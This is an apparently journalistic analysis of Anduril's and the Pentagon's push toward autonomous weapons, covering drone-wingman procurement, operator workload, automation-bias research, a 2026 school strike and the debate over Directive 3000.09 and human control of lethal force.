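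When Gallagher asked each witness what one thing he would order the Pentagon to do, Taiclet said it should plan around missions as well as products. To shoot down enemy aircraft, for instance, it could connect an existing satellite to a command centre in Hawaii and an F-35 fighter over the South China Sea. Such links could improve a mission every three to six months without new hardware. Schimpf said the Pentagon should reopen weapons contracts to competition more often, because a company has little reason to improve on a rival's missile if the contract is closed for 10, 20 or 30 years.

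Each answer suits the company that gave it, since Lockheed gains if software extends the life of its aircraft and missiles, and Anduril gains if the government reopens those contracts. The Patriot example still counts against the claim that old weapons cannot keep up, because software made an expensive, advanced system more useful. But software did not make the interceptors cheap or plentiful. Both companies needed more suppliers for that. Taiclet said that only two significant American makers of solid rocket motors remained, and both he and Schimpf were trying to add another.

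Taiclet also wanted the industry to agree on common standards, as mobile phone companies had. Before joining Lockheed, he ran American Tower, which operates phone masts. He said mobile networks used three competing standards in the early 2000s, and progress sped up once the industry settled on one and companies licensed their technology to each other. He feared that three or four incompatible approaches to command and control would serve the military poorly.

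### Who should own the shared software?

A common system needs an owner. Taiclet's model would make an industry body the owner, and the largest contractors would probably have the most influence in it. Lattice is another option, a platform that one company owns and others connect to. The Air Force has chosen a third option for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. The government owns the interface, and companies compete to supply the software and the aircraft it connects.

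The interface, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, separates mission software from the aircraft so that the Air Force can move a program from one type of jet to another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) announced that flight tests had begun with Shield AI's software on Anduril's jet and software from Collins, part of the defence group RTX, on General Atomics' rival jet.

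In June the Air Force went further and bought the mission software separately. It chose six suppliers and funded three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, for the first of two six-month contests. It plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets pilots' needs, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril could therefore build a jet that flies missions on a competitor's software.

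This looks like the best of the three arrangements for the buyer. It produces the repeated competition that Schimpf asked Congress for, and no supplier controls the connection that its rivals need. Switching would still take work, because pilots would have to learn how a new program behaves and testers would have to repeat their checks. The government also has to keep the interface up to date, because an outdated one will hold back every company at once.

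### The autonomous fighter goes into production

The jets are a test of whether autonomy can add mass at a reasonable price. Anduril's entry is called Fury, or FQ-44. In September 2025, Anduril vice-president Diem Salmon said the date of its first flight depended on work on its flight software, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Plans First Collaborative Combat Aircraft Flight In Semi-Autonomous Mode*. Anduril wanted Fury to taxi, take off and land without a pilot controlling it by stick and throttle, even on its first flight. General Atomics had already flown its jet in August. Anduril said it was doing the hard part first so that later tests would go faster.

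On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered both jets into production, four months ahead of schedule. It expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In 2024 Schimpf predicted that drones of this class, unlike the F-35, would be affordable enough to have several suppliers. The decision to buy two designs supports his prediction.

The price is less certain. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 jets, or $30 million each. This is based on the programme's original cost target, so it doesn't show what the Air Force is paying. Even if the target holds, one jet would cost as much as 300 of the $100,000 drones Schimpf describes. The jet is cheap compared with a crewed fighter, but too expensive for any air force to lose casually.

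Anduril rolled out the first Fury from its Ohio factory on 28 July (The Aviationist, 2026). The company says the line can deliver up to 150 a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Air Force awards production contracts to Anduril for drone wingmen*. If so, it could match the Air Force's initial purchase in about a year. General Atomics has brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help it meet "surging" Air Force demand over the next six years, according to Trevithick's (2026) *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*.

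The Air Force has committed to producing the jets before seeing the whole concept work. They depend on *human-machine teaming*, in which machines do some tasks and people direct, approve or supervise them. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Fury had flown alongside F-35s by September, but that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming. If the software falls short, the Air Force will own many jets that need more human attention than it planned for, though it could at least try another company's software.

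### Would risking fewer troops prevent wars?

Schimpf also argues that autonomous weapons deter attacks. He told George that being able to fight without risking its troops lowers the United States' "political cost of engaging", which gives enemies more reason to believe that it will respond. The United States can also give the machines to allies so that they can defend themselves. He expects this to be stabilising because countries would find it harder to get their way by force.

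The obvious objection is that leaders can choose force more easily when it carries less political risk. A president who expects few American deaths has one less reason to avoid a war, whether to defend an ally or to attack someone else. Other governments can make the same calculation, and Schimpf has said that China is investing in similar technology. Sending machines may also signal less commitment than sending people. Troops stationed in an ally's territory deter attacks partly because an attacker who kills them can expect their country to retaliate, and losing drones creates much less pressure to retaliate.

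Gallagher's view of China bears on both sides of this dispute. He told the hearing that authoritarian governments are less sensitive to casualties than democracies, which would make uncrewed weapons especially useful to the United States. He also thought that Xi Jinping might accept losing China's whole navy in exchange for Taiwan. If so, the threat of heavy losses would not deter him. He would have to believe that the invasion would fail, which depends on how many weapons the defenders have in place beforehand.

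Schimpf's claim is therefore strongest for weapons that help a country defend its own coast or airspace, such as interceptors and short-range drones. It is weaker for long-range missiles, which also make it easier to strike first. The United States fired about 850 Tomahawks, which carry no crew, at Iran in four weeks. Its leaders might have gone to war without these missiles, but having them did not prevent the war.

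## What is left for the human to decide?

In Schimpf's division of work, machines search, recognise objects, plan routes and propose actions. A person sets the mission and decides whether to attack, and the commander who uses a weapon is accountable for its effects. This leaves open how long the person has for each decision, and how much the software has already determined by then.

In George and Schimpf's 2025 interview, Schimpf gave the example of an attack on an airfield in which a commander sends out drones in waves. When the drones find a threat, they "pop up to the human to ask to engage or not". Schimpf expects this to make decisions better as well as faster. People now use up their attention on mechanical tasks, and he thinks they would judge better if software did those tasks and explained what an enemy's movements might mean. He cited Palantir's work in Ukraine, where software spots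 what looks like a tank in a satellite image and a person then decides whether it is a legitimate military target.

### How much autonomy would Schimpf allow?

Schimpf treats this arrangement as a starting point. He told George that early systems should automate the basics and be very predictable, and that more sophisticated ones can follow as trust grows. Anduril and the military will have to work out how far to go, which he calls "a matter of policy and degree and scope". In the meantime, he doesn't want to design "anything that precludes more advanced forms of this over time". A drone built on that principle needs permission because its current settings require it, and a later policy could change those settings without replacing the drone.

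Schimpf's prediction to Axios that robots alone will "never" wage wars doesn't set a limit on what software decides either, because a war would still be an attempt to make people give in even if software chose every target.

Schimpf also told George that it is "unethical to not apply these technologies" to such problems. He argued that decisions about force are so serious that the people who make them should have the best tools good engineers can build. That is a strong argument for any tool that improves these decisions, but someone has to show that a particular tool improves them.

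Schimpf argues for autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio links that remotely piloted drones depend on. But when a drone has lost its link, no operator can tell it whether to engage. It can hold fire, which gives the enemy a reason to jam it, or it can follow instructions given before take-off. In the second case a person still decides, but earlier and with less information.

Schimpf's most detailed public remarks on human control date from 2023 to early 2025. He talked to Garfinkle in 2026 about the responsibility of making weapons, but the published profile included nothing on who should approve a strike. Brose, Anduril's president, went further that month in Ross Douthat's *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026), a New York Times interview. Douthat asked whether fast-moving operations might turn the human into a rubber stamp. Brose replied that he could "absolutely"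 imagine a world in which "we build lethal autonomous weapons" and use them as Douthat described. He meant in declared war zones that civilian ships and aircraft have been warned to avoid. He would set a much higher bar for machines that hunt targets than for those that shoot down incoming missiles, since people under missile attack may be too slow to defend themselves.

These are Brose's views, and Schimpf may not share all of them. They are compatible with Schimpf's refusal to rule out more advanced designs, but harder to reconcile with his assurance that nobody is talking about letting AI decide who lives and dies.

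### Can one person keep up?

Researchers who study human-robot teams call the number of machines that one person can handle *fan-out*, and estimate it with a simple formula:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before turning to the next one. The added 1 is the machine the operator is dealing with at that moment.

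In an invented example, 20 drones search a coastline and each flags a suspicious object every 10 minutes. Together they raise 120 flags an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to decide on each flag, the formula gives 10 / 0.5 + 1, or 21 machines, so one person can just about manage. But that leaves no slack for the bursts of flags that will come when several drones pass over the same harbour. If a careful decision takes two minutes, fan-out drops to six. The formula also leaves out the time the operator needs to remember what each drone was doing, so the real figure is probably lower.

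Software could filter out nine flags in ten, leaving the operator 12 decisions an hour, with five minutes for each. But it would dismiss the other 108 flags without human review. If it were wrong about one in fifty of those, the operator would miss about two important objects an hour. One might be a missile launcher, and another an ambulance parked beside a target the operator is about to approve. The engineers who set the filter's threshold, perhaps months earlier, would have made part of the decision.

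Schimpf's claim in 2023 that one operator could control hundreds of systems therefore depends on what the systems are doing. Drones in a fight need much more attention than drones patrolling empty sea, which may need very little. For air combat, Brose described to Douthat one pilot flying with "three or four or five" robotic wingmen. He wants that pilot in the air nearby so the aircraft can stay in contact when jamming cuts longer links, and he called this necessary for using the technology ethically. He also said that analyses by Anduril and the government show human-machine teams beating either people or machines alone, but he didn't name any.

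### Will the operator disagree with the machine?

More time helps only if operators use it to check the software. Two recent experiments used military decisions to test *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. Participants then saw one image again without its mark, judged whether it showed an enemy or a civilian, and heard a robot agree or disagree. They could change their judgment before deciding whether to fire. The robot's advice was random, but participants reversed their judgment in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

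The experiment was deliberately hard. The participants weren't trained operators, saw each image very briefly, and had no way of learning that the robot was useless. A soldier who has used a system for months may know its weak spots. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could leave them with the level of knowledge at which over-reliance is worst. That matters for Schimpf's plan to move counter-drone defence from specialists to soldiers everywhere.

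A 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, showed that formal human approval may guarantee little. The targeting system involved was Palantir's Maven, not Lattice. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the work. Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

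If old intelligence was the main cause, people could have made the same mistake without AI. But human approvers are supposed to catch bad information wherever it comes from. An approver who sees only the system's own file on a target, and has a minute to read it, is unlikely to catch it.

### Should the rules cover use or design?

In December 2023 Schimpf submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security. He wanted the government to field autonomous systems widely, keep the military's own testing, and regulate how forces use the systems rather than how companies develop them. According to the Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements from the Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum on Artificial Intelligence*, the other speakers included Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and critics of government surveillance and secrecy from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center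 for Justice.

There are good reasons for rules to focus on use rather than development. The same recognition software can find a shipwrecked sailor or a target, and an armed drone is far more dangerous over a city than over open sea. Unlike a legislator writing rules for code, a commander knows the place, the enemy and the civilians nearby. Development rules could also go out of date quickly, and would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones.

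But engineers can build some failures into a weapon before any commander acts. They choose the images that train a recognition system, and if those include few ambulances, the system may mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. They also decide whether the screen shows how uncertain the software's output is, and whether an operator can call off an attack after launch. A commander in the field can refuse to use a badly designed weapon but can't correct the design, and may not know that anything is wrong.

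Schimpf would presumably answer that military testing finds such faults. It finds some, but testers can try only a small share of the situations a war produces, and faults found late are expensive to fix. Testing also needs money, and the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its independent operational test office by two-thirds, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), an article in Arms Control Today. Without strong testing, Schimpf's proposal loses its main protection against design errors.

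### What the Pentagon requires now

American policy already regulates design through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

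The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Its main demands are more specific:

- Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
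- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

Under the second approval rule, a new version of a weapon needs a fresh review at both stages if its algorithms, missions or targets are substantially different and it falls outside what officials approved. This is awkward for software-defined weapons like Anduril's, which the company wants to update constantly. How often they need a new review depends heavily on how officials interpret "substantially".

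Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are many supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships against incoming drones or missiles. Jammers and other non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons that autonomously target equipment are also exempt. Much of Anduril's counter-drone work probably falls under these exemptions, though the requirements for testing and human judgment still apply.

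The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A weapon designed on Schimpf's principle, with room for more advanced forms later, could fit that description. The military would have to review the weapon before adding an autonomous mode, by which time it might already own thousands of them.

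The directive also leaves a gap around software like Lattice. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, although a network of unarmed sensors may determine which targets an operator ever sees. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Review would then cover the filter in the 20-drone example as well as the missile.

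Neither the Pentagon nor Anduril reads the directive as a ban. Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Brose told Douthat the same thing about lethal autonomous weapons: "You're not not allowed to do that." He thinks military bureaucracies are more cautious than people realize, because a malfunctioning weapon can kill their own troops.

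### A policy under revision

The Pentagon's caution is under political pressure. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers of AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human input.

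The Senate Armed Services Committee took a different approach in the defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology but would also write the existing review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also bars autonomous systems from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and asks the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon.

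Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to fight with these machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, argues that the command and Project Meridian, which Luckey helps direct, lack oversight and invite conflicts of interest. Writing the rules for weapons is separate from Meridian's work, but Schimpf's preference for regulating how weapons are used still puts a lot of trust in the Pentagon.

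Brose told Douthat that a weapons company shouldn't have a veto over how an elected government uses its products, and that a company which can't accept this should stay out of defence. On these grounds, he criticised the AI company Anthropic for refusing contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Brose's position is reasonable as a view of democracy, but Anduril decides before the sale what its weapons can do and which controls they have. It can't pass responsibility for those choices to the buyer.

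### The case against machines that choose their targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, objected in a 2021 position that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when or where. The laws of war require people to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Those judgments depend on circumstances that can change after launch, such as when a school bus stops beside a military truck. The Red Cross also holds that a machine that kills people based on sensor data takes away their dignity, however accurate it is. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to limit the rest by target, area, duration and scale.

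TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* quotes Luckey's argument that there is no moral high ground in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. He is right that a weapon with good sensors could be better than an indiscriminate one, but a mine is a low standard for comparison. For most of Anduril's weapons, the realistic alternative is the same drone with a person approving the target, and Luckey's argument doesn't show that removing the person would make the drone safer.

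Brose replies that existing laws, doctrine and testing have accommodated new weapons before and can accommodate these. His position is closer to the Red Cross's than it first appears, because both find machines that intercept missiles less troubling than machines that target people. They disagree over whether machines that target people could ever be acceptable. Brose would allow them in some war zones after enough testing. Testing might resolve the Red Cross's worry about unpredictable effects, but not the objection about dignity, which would apply even to a perfect machine.

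Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. The accountability problem bears directly on Schimpf's rule that the commander answers for the weapon. If a commander follows the approved procedure and an unnoticed recognition fault sends a drone into a clinic, punishing the commander for an error they couldn't foresee seems unfair, and courts may be unable to convict without proof of intent or recklessness. The engineers and testers can each point to somebody else's approval.

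Armies already hold commanders responsible for failures they didn't personally cause, and can remove them from their posts without a criminal trial. Schimpf's principle of accountability can work in that sense, but only if investigators can find out what the software showed the commander, what it left out, and why. Anduril's first prototype of the Army's command network would have made that hard because it kept no log of its users' actions. The principle therefore needs a design requirement like the one in the Senate committee's draft, which would legally require records of target selection for the weapons it covers.
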